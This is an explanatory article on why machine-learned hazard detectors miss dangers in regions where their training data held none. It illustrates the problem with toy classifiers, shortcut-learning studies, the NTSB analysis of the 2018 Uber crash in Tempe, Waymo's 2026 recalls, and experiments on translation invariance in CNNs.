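# Detecting hazards in regions where training data almost never contained hazards

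## How a model can learn that a place is safe

A hazard detector checks whether an input, such as a camera image, a patient's record, a network log or a piece of text, contains something dangerous. Engineers used to write the rules for this by hand, but most detectors now use a machine learning model fitted to past examples, each usually labeled safe or dangerous.

Hazards are unevenly spread in training data. A street may have no accident on record, and a supplier may never have shipped a bad part. A model trained on such records can learn where danger happens as well as what it looks like, which usually makes it more accurate. This becomes a problem when a hazard appears where the records show little or no danger, as happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road away from any crosswalk.

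The *hazard feature* is the part of an input that makes it dangerous, such as a person on the road or a harmful request in a text. A *region* is a set of inputs that share a place, context or source, for example one corner of an image, one street or one trusted supplier.

### Two rules, one set of examples

Suppose the training data come from two regions, a familiar one and an always-safe one, and contain the hazard feature only in the familiar one.

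| | Familiar region | Always-safe region |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard feature present | dangerous | no examples |
| Hazard feature absent | safe | safe |

The top right-hand corner is an *empty cell*, a combination of hazard feature and region that never occurs in the training data, although each occurs separately. At least two rules fit the other three cells. The general rule is "danger if the feature is present". The regional rule is "danger if the feature is present and the region is the familiar one". Their predictions differ only in the empty cell, so no number of further examples from the other three can distinguish them.

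When more than one rule fits the training data, the learning method's *inductive bias* determines which one the model learns. AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, gives a simple example. Someone logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines. The curve is passable between the points but falls forever beyond them, because the method can only continue in straight lines.

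In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or a count of white pixels. Each of its units had its own connection to every pixel, and it learned location. Its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in each other's corners. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it slides the same small filters over the whole picture.

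Which features a model relies on can also depend on how easy they are to learn. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images made of four smaller pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. With ordinary training, the networks used only the picture of a handwritten digit, and they never beat chance on tests where only one of the other three pictures predicted the label. A model can similarly ignore a hazard's features when they are harder to learn than those of its surroundings.

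Large data sets also normally have empty cells. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, and found most of the cells empty. They then trained image networks on small grids of shapes and colours with some pairings left out. With four times as many images of the same pairings, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on the missing ones. Each shape in this run came in only one colour, so more images of the same kind could not teach the network to tell shape and colour apart. More varied pairings did help, and networks that had seen over three quarters of the grid mostly scored above 90 per cent on the rest.

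### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A linear classifier shows how the choice between the two rules comes out. Let h = 1 when the hazard feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Let r = 1 in the familiar region and 0 in the always-safe one. The classifier computes a score

f = w_h·h + w_r·r + b

and flags the input as dangerous when f is above zero. The *maximum-margin* version requires a score of at least +1 for every dangerous training example and at most −1 for every safe one. Among all weights that meet this demand, it takes those with the smallest w_h² + w_r². The criterion is less arbitrary than it looks: ordinary logistic regression, trained for long enough on examples that a straight line can separate, drifts towards the same answer.

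With all three cells filled, the demands are:

- safe, always-safe region: b ≤ −1
- safe, familiar region: w_r + b ≤ −1
- dangerous, familiar region: w_h + w_r + b ≥ 1

The last two lines together require w_h to be at least 2. The solution with the smallest weights is w_h = 2, w_r = 0, b = −1. It gives the region no weight, so a hazard in the empty cell scores 2 − 1 = +1, the same as the hazards in the training data, and the classifier flags it.

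If we remove the safe examples from the familiar region, the middle constraint disappears, leaving b ≤ −1 and w_h + w_r + b ≥ 1. The feature and the region now always occur together, so the solution with the smallest weights weights them equally, with w_h = 1, w_r = 1 and b = −1. The empty cell then scores 0, which is exactly on the boundary.

Finally, suppose the feature marking the familiar region is larger, with r = 3 instead of 1, as might happen when a background fills most of a photograph and a pedestrian fills little of it. The requirement becomes w_h + 3w_r ≥ 2. The weights that meet it with the smallest sum of squares are w_h = 0.2 and w_r = 0.6. Their sum of squares is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, compared with 4 if all the weight were on the hazard feature. The classifier has now largely learned to detect the region. It calls a hazard outside the familiar region (the empty cell) safe, with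 a score of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and it raises a false alarm on a harmless input from the familiar region, with a score of 1.8 − 1 = +0.8.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, prove the general form of this effect: the maximum-margin criterion penalises weight less in directions where the data vary more. In their simulation, a misleading feature, scaled up fivefold, agreed with the label in 90 per cent of the training examples, and plain logistic regression relied on it. Whitening the data first, which gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations, restored nearly perfect accuracy as long as the examples outnumbered the irrelevant features. But the other 10 per cent of their examples contradicted the misleading feature, whereas no example in the toy case does. Dividing r by 3 there only returns the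 score to 0, because rescaling adds no evidence about the missing combination.

How far to trust the happy result of +1 is another matter. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied a similar data set with all four cells filled, two of them thinly. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the background there too, however lopsided the counts. They found two ways in which the result breaks down:

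- Real images vary, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate many of them than to separate a few. It then becomes cheaper to sort the majority by background and to spend the remaining weight on the few exceptions.
- Nobody trains for ever. Early in training the background picks up weight in proportion to how often it agrees with the label, and this weight fades, relative to the rest, only as fast as one over the logarithm of the training time.

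A further leak appears in models that can memorise combinations. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses kernel models, a mathematically tractable stand-in for some neural networks. For a pair seen in training, such a model adds up a value for each part and a value for the pair itself. An unseen pair has no pair value, so its score is just the hazard feature's value plus the region's. If the pair values make up a share m of every training score, the unseen pair scores 1 − m, where the simple classifier gave 1. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorization leak, and it occurs even when the model has found the correct rule.

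### Two meanings of "local"

A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, makes the same mistake as the linear classifier in the last version above, where r = 3. A hazard in the always-safe region sits at the point (1, 0). The safe example at (0, 0) is 1 away and the dangerous example at (1, 3) is 3 away, so the rule labels the hazard safe.

The agreement is accidental, as other training sets show.

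| Safe examples come from | Value of r in the familiar region | Linear score in the empty cell | Nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| both regions | 1 | +1 (flagged) | tie |
| always-safe region only | 1 | 0 (on the boundary) | tie |
| always-safe region only | 3 | −0.8 (called safe) | safe |
| both regions | 3 | +1 (flagged) | safe |
| familiar region only | 3 | +1 (flagged) | dangerous |

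Once the familiar region has safe examples again, the linear classifier recovers but the nearest-neighbour rule does not. In the bottom row, where the training data includes no examples from the always-safe region, the nearest-neighbour rule classifies the hazard correctly. Adding harmless examples from that region makes it fail.

People call both kinds of method "local", but the two have different biases. *Local-feature bias* is a preference for judging small parts of an input by the same rule wherever they lie. A convolutional network has this bias, and the linear classifier has a one-number version of it when w_r is zero. It may let a detector find hazards in a region where the training data contained none. *Nearness bias* is a preference for giving a whole input the same label as the training inputs most similar to it. It applies the region's safe label to whatever appears there, and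 this effect is stronger the more the region dominates the measure of similarity.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) reports an experiment with the same design as this table. In one test, on film reviews, the review's sentiment stood for the hazard feature and the presence of the word "film" stood for the region. A small network that had never seen the word in training (the bottom row) correctly judged 84 per cent of the held-out reviews containing it. The researchers then added reviews containing the word to the training data, all with the opposite sentiment to the held-out ones (the row above). Accuracy on the held-out reviews fell to 30.1 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

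The same thing happened with photographs of faces. A network trained to tell men from women recognised blond men 60 per cent of the time when its training data included blond women but no blond men. When the researchers removed the blond women too, accuracy on blond men rose to 75 per cent. The complete absence of blond men caused the penalty more than the overall correlation between hair colour and sex did. When the researchers kept the correlation equally strong but included examples of all four combinations of hair colour and sex, the penalty disappeared. Adding even a modest number of real hazards from the quiet region may therefore help more than extensive rebalancing elsewhere.

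The same architecture can be biased towards rules or towards similarity. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) presented the three filled cells in two ways to small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. When the networks learned the examples in their weights during training, they followed the general rule on the held-out cell every time. When the examples were in the input with the question, the networks split their answers evenly between the two labels, as they would if they judged purely by similarity. A language model with 70 billion parameters leaned part of the way towards the rule here, and one with a billion hardly did. These results may not hold for current models, but they make it unsafe to infer a detector's bias from its architecture alone.

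Local-feature bias can also cause errors, because the region sometimes does change what counts as dangerous. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is ordinary in the Antarctic and alarming in the Amazon rainforest. A detector that applied one temperature rule everywhere would be wrong in one of the two places. A designer can't tell from the three filled cells whether the region changes what counts as dangerous in a given case.

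### How a region comes to look safe

It matters, then, why the region has no hazards on record. There are three common reasons, and they call for different repairs.

Hazards may never have occurred in a region. The training data then contains no examples of them there, so the model's inductive bias determines what it predicts if one appears. The region's *hazard prior* is the probability of danger assumed before anyone examines the present input. It should depend on whether something prevents hazards in the region or they have been absent only by chance.

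Training data can also make a region look safe when hazards did occur there, but somebody prevented the harm or nobody recorded it. For example, if a guard turns back every intruder, the log contains no burglaries. The data then includes examples with the hazard feature in the always-safe region, but they are wrongly labeled "safe". Adding one such example to the toy data changes the maximum-margin weights to w_h = 2, w_r = 2, b = −3, which gives that combination a score of −1. Of the two rules, only the regional one now fits the data, so a better inductive bias cannot help. The fix has to come from better labels or from knowing what the guard was doing. Unrecorded hazards are probably common. Ruff and colleagues point out that most data sets for this kind of work have no labels at all, so nobody knows which entries are anomalies.

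The remaining possibility is that a designer assumed the hazard would not occur, and so left it out of the list of things the system should look for or limited where the system looks. Training examples cannot correct this, because the program has no score for them to change. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, explains why such assumptions are hard to avoid. An engineer who describes the expected inputs of a landing system (clear sky, altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, the sun well up) can always add another condition, and cannot know when the description is complete.

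Valentin also proposes a way to test the effect of gaps that contain no training examples, by removing a random combination of features from the training data, retraining, and comparing accuracy on that combination with the usual accuracy. This reveals the learner's bias. But the test only works on combinations that have examples to remove, so applying its results to a combination that never had any is an extrapolation.

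### Measuring a detector

Where dangerous examples are scarce everywhere, engineers often use *normal-only training* instead of learning two classes. They fit a detector to safe examples alone, and it flags whatever departs from them. In Ruff and colleagues' formal version, the detector estimates how probable each input is under normal conditions and flags those whose probability is at or below a cut-off. The top row of the table is then empty, and a hazard in the always-safe region has no special disadvantage, provided that the estimate responds to the hazard feature. It may fail to respond, because of the r = 3 problem again: Ruff and colleagues warn that features with a wide range of values can dominate the distances and mask an anomaly.

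Nearly all detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a *threshold*. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe inputs that the detector flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous inputs that it misses. With its threshold at zero, the r = 3 classifier has rates of zero on the two cells it trained on, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would not reveal any errors. On a test with equal numbers from all four cells, it misses the hazards in the always-safe region and flags the harmless inputs in the familiar region, so both rates are 50 per cent.

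The *base rate* is the share of all inputs that are dangerous, and it strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector has a false negative rate of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 hazards and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Researchers often summarize performance with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, describes it in plain language as the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the four-cell test above, the dangerous inputs score +1 and −0.8 and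 the safe ones +0.8 and −1. The dangerous input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent definition, which is one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each dangerous input in turn.

By that definition, AUROC can be high even when the detector fails in an empty cell. If 2 per cent of the dangerous inputs in a test come from the always-safe region and score below every safe input, while the other dangerous inputs score above every safe input, the AUROC is 0.98. That looks excellent, even though the detector fails completely in that region. The more common criticism of AUROC concerns rare events. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports the argument that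 AUROC is misleading in such cases because it does not reflect how hard it is to catch most hazards while keeping most alarms genuine, or the consequences of each kind of error.

Many researchers therefore prefer the AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are genuine against the share of hazards caught, though it may be a worse choice for regions where hazards are rare. McDermott and colleagues prove that when hazards are rare enough in one group of inputs, and the scores in that group match the true probabilities, the single correction that most improves the AUPRC will almost certainly be in the other group. In one of their simulations, with hazard rates of 5 and 1 per cent, selecting models by AUPRC made the ranking within the low-rate group worse than at the start.

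## The pedestrian who crossed away from the crosswalk, Tempe 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo XC90, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software had done.

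Uber's engineers had themselves written an assumption of safety into the software. Its predictions of where people would go left out the possibility that someone away from a crosswalk intended to cross the road.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, doing 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It carried radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their readings to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the labels and predictions changed.

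| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
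| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The car had begun to slow a little earlier, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

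Detection worked in the narrow sense that the radar picked Herzberg up from about 350 feet away and the software tracked an object at her position until impact. But until the last second and a half, the software never predicted that the object would be in front of the car.

### How the software predicted a path

The software predicted an object's possible paths from its tracking history (its previous positions) and a *goal* (what an object with that label would typically do in that place).

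- A vehicle in a traffic lane generally received the goal of travelling along the lane, and a bicycle could receive the same one.
- An object with the label "other" received no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk received no explicit goal either. The software might still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

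The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Each time it relabeled the woman walking across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one in a lane the car was not using. Without past observations of her, it based its prediction on the assumption that objects in that part of the road stayed put or followed the lane.

The goals may have affected the prediction even when some history was available. The log records no change of label between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had up to a second of movement to use, yet it still predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. This suggests that the lane influenced the prediction more than the pedestrian's direction of movement did, though the NTSB cautions that the prediction drew on more factors than its table lists.

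### The press version

News reports overstated the crosswalk rule. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported that the car "wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers" and had not classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was outside a crosswalk. WUNC's headline, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), also fits that reading.

The reporters' mistake is partly understandable, because the claim goes back to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, and the final report repeats it almost unchanged. But both documents also describe how the software worked, and those descriptions contradict the claim. The software first labelled an object from sensor data and then assigned it a goal, and the crosswalk mattered only in the second step. In its analysis, the NTSB writes that the system "could detect and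 identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

Since the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, adding a goal for jaywalking pedestrians and changing nothing else would not have altered its predictions. Keeping the tracking history each time the label changed would probably have helped more, because a series of positions moving steadily across the road indicates a crossing whatever the object is. The NTSB lists the misclassification, the lost history and the missing goal together as reasons for the wrong prediction, without ranking them.

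The NTSB's only comment on why the labels kept changing is that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. A classifier that had seen few people pushing bicycles across dark roads might behave like this, but that is conjecture, and the NTSB does not blame the training data. The missing goal was a design decision, so more examples of jaywalkers might have made the labels more stable but could not have added the goal.

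### What the street's record could show

Records made North Mill Avenue look safe for pedestrians. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north along it. In June 2018, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a stretch of about 500 feet, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. The crash history for the area listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years.

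The NTSB does not suggest that Uber's engineers relied on this record, and the assumption was not specific to the street. The same software ran on the whole fleet of these Volvos, and Uber was testing in five places, from San Francisco to Toronto. The record would have been a poor defence of the assumption anyway, partly because ten years without an injury puts only a loose limit on the true rate.

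The assumption was about crossings, but an injury record counts only collisions. A crossing ends in injury only if the driver and the pedestrian both fail to avoid each other. If one person a day crossed there, and the two of them avoided an injury 9,999 times in 10,000, ten years would bring about 3,650 crossings and most likely no injuries. Part of that safety comes from drivers who notice people in the road and slow down. A car built on the assumption that nobody will cross removes some of that protection, which makes the past injury record a poor guide to future risk.

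There was also direct evidence that people did cross. Uber's test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves. (In its analysis, the NTSB wrote "occasionally" instead.) Uber trained its operators for such encounters on a closed course, using motorised dummies. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing, which suggests that someone expected people to cross there.

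Valentin's landing system showed that no list of assumptions is complete, but Uber's own training staff had already identified this missing hazard. A company can check for such gaps by comparing what its software can predict with what its operators have encountered on the road. The NTSB concluded that anyone testing in a city should anticipate people crossing between junctions, and that Uber had not adequately managed the risk.

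### A second without braking

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During this wait, called *action suppression*, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. The software gave the operator no audible alert when the wait began.

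Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The fear was reasonable because real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, and a car that stops suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving them, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking contributed to any of these collisions.

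Once the second was over, the software applied full permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. As a result, the software braked less for hazards it recognised too late to avoid.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how these rules affected the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. To stop in time, it needed a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was more than the software could command but slightly less than the 9 m/s² that police estimated the car could achieve on that road. Braking immediately at the permitted 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but at the permitted build-up of 5 m/s³ the brakes needed more than a second to reach that level.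 If Uber had removed the suppression and allowed braking to soften an impact, but kept the build-up limit, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves, so the real results would have been somewhat worse.

Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 runs because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect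 sensors, which favours its product, but the British organisation Thatcham Research ran a test with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the result supported the same conclusion.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be reasonable in an experimental system that makes mistakes. It objected to using the pause in a car that was not programmed to brake just to reduce the severity of a crash, and whose other automatic safeguards were off.

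### The replay with later software

Uber stopped road testing after the crash and resumed that December with different software. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber had also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking builds up, from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact. It left Volvo's emergency braking on.

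At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its driving software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

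The replay shows that the sensor data contained enough information to save her. It is weaker evidence about how the software would handle the next unexpected hazard, because Uber tested it on the case that had prompted many of the changes. The replay also does not show which change mattered. The new version classified her correctly, which neither a new goal nor a longer memory would explain by itself, and the NTSB notes that this version contained other changes too.

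Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, a much easier setting than a 45 mph road. The original fear of false alarms may still have been justified at higher speeds.

### The operator and the company

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB did not mention the path predictor in that statement. The operator looked down 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed otherwise.

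An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The street lighting was adequate, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. This is a strong reason to rank the operator's inattention first among the causes. The agency also found that Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing there, and that the high level of methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgement.

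But Uber had made the operator its main safeguard in emergencies, and people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites research showing it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. A person who has watched dozens of uneventful trips may come to expect another one, much as a model trained on data with almost no hazards may predict that there are none.

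Uber could have guarded against that. Each test car carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a competitor, used two. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber's testing unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

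The agency's reasoning about the software fits this ranking. It expected an experimental system to have blind spots, and asked what would prevent them from causing a death. That seems right as an account of the crash, but the design assumption would matter more in a car with nobody at the wheel.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo runs taxis with no operator on board in several US cities. In May 2026 it recalled vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. As in Tempe, detecting the hazard was not enough. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,791, and Waymo had already given all of them an interim fix when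 it filed its report.

A second recall that summer concerned closed lanes that the cars treated as open. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six incidents in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a response. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Software that gives too much weight to avoiding other hazards can treat a lane closed for roadworks as free space to move into.

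By 29 June Waymo had updated the software on all 3,871 recalled vehicles to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among competing hazards and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how the cars handled closures planned in advance and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Slowing down on suspicion is close to the opposite of Uber's action suppression. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of an emergency stop, so the software can use a lower threshold for reacting.

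It did not end the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. No one was hurt. The department cited recurring incursions despite Waymo's corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, then issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. When Waymo announced the recalls, it was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

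## Letters and animals shown where the training images never had them

Uber's engineers wrote the crosswalk assumption by hand, so we can learn little from the Tempe crash about what a network learns by itself when one part of a scene never contained a hazard. Researchers can isolate that learning by training a network on images with objects in one part of the picture, then showing it the same objects elsewhere. Most convolutional networks fail this test, although many people expected them to pass because of how they are built. With the right training, they can learn to pass.

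### Weights that never change

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. The unit multiplies each pixel's brightness x by its weight w and adds up the results:

z = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + b

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its *gradient*, the rate at which the network's error L changes as the weight changes. For the weight on pixel i, the gradient is

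∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂z)·x_i

If pixel i is black in every training image, x_i is always 0, so the gradient for its weight is also 0 and the weight keeps its random initial value. If the training images show letters only on the left of a black canvas, the weights for the right side stay random, and the unit's response to a letter there doesn't depend on what it learned about letters in training.

If the right side contains other things, the weights there do change, but only to help detect those things. Training on a pedestrian's outline in one corner doesn't help the first layer detect the same outline in the opposite corner, because the two corners share no weights. The network that sorted stars from moons by location also had a first layer that shared no weights between locations.

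### One filter for the whole picture

A convolutional layer uses one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. For a single row of pixels and a filter with weights f[−k] to f[k], the response at position t is

y[t] = Σ f[j]·x[t − j], with j running from −k to k

Because the weights are the same at every position t (*weight sharing*), each weight's gradient sums contributions from the whole picture. An object on the left therefore trains the same filter that is applied on the right, which is a clear case of local-feature bias.

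A filter moves along a row of eight pixels and adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour. If an object makes pixels 2 and 3 equal to 1 and the rest are 0, the responses are 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the object moves four places to the right, they become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1. The responses move with the object, a property called *equivariance*. A detector needs *invariance*, which means its final answer stays the same wherever the object is.

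Convolution alone does not provide invariance. A later step has to discard the position, for example by keeping only the largest response, which is 2 in both cases. *Global average pooling* keeps the mean instead, which is 4/7 in both cases.

VGG16, a widely used network from 2014, has no such step. It passes its final grid of responses to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position in the grid. This brings back the problem of the unused pixels later in the network. In the eight-pixel example, an object on the left leaves the last four responses at zero, so the weights on them never change.

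Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, measured how much of a shift in the input image remains after each stage of a network. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the shift was still visible after three convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers cancelled more of it than the convolutional layers did. When the researchers reduced the final grid to a single cell, leaving no spatial layout, the network tolerated shifts much better. They warn that such a small grid may hold too little information for harder tasks.

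### Position leaks in from the edges

Pooling does not remove all information about position, because filters behave differently near the border. A filter centred on the first pixel extends beyond the image, so engineers usually surround the image with zeros (zero padding). With the usual amount of padding, a filter with five weights applies all five to a pixel in the middle as it slides along a row, but only three to the first pixel. A filter can therefore learn to respond to an object everywhere except near one edge.

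Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed an identical patch in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network to tell the two locations apart. The network had one convolutional layer followed by global max pooling. It was right every time, whereas a network that couldn't detect position could only have guessed. Stacking layers spreads the effect of the image's edges further inwards. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still tell the locations apart with a border of 128 pixels around them. That is wider than the 112 pixels that separate the centre of a standard 224-pixel image from its nearest edge.

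In their next experiment, the networks could use a pair's vertical position as a shortcut. The task was to say whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top of the image, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. The researchers then tested the networks with these positions unchanged and with them swapped.

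| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same places | Accuracy, places swapped |
|---|---|---|
| no padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| image wraps around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| extra zero padding, so that every weight reaches every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks had learned the blocks' positions and almost nothing about their order. The last two could not use position, and they scored lower on the test that resembled the training data. A developer who chose between these networks by ordinary test accuracy would therefore pick one that fails when the blocks' positions change. With 50 training images per category, the extra padding also raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 26.4 to 31.1 per cent. It made little difference when training data was plentiful.

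Border effects can also make a detector miss real hazards. *Mind the Pad* (2020) describes a traffic-light detector in which zero padding caused blind spots at certain positions in the image. When the researchers trained it with padding that mirrored the image's edge, it detected lights placed in those spots.

### Fifty-pixel letters on an empty canvas

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested networks over much larger distances. They shrank each image to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it halfway up the left edge of a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained a network on these images until it classified at least 95 per cent of them correctly, then showed it the same images all over the canvas. Because the images were the same, any loss of accuracy had to come from the change in position.

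With 26 handwritten letters shown at only one location in training, VGG16 scored about 5 per cent across the canvas, where guessing would give 3.8 per cent. A VGG16 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, scored 84 per cent after learning the letters at that same location. The photographs looked nothing like letters on a black background, so the network must have learned something general about position from them.

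The researchers ran the same comparison on seven networks and five other sets of images, including clothes, Japanese characters and rendered objects. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy at positions not used in training every time. Without pretraining, only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the sets, and the researchers could not say for certain why. Adding Kayhan and van Gemert's extra padding to a version of VGG16 helped only slightly over these distances.

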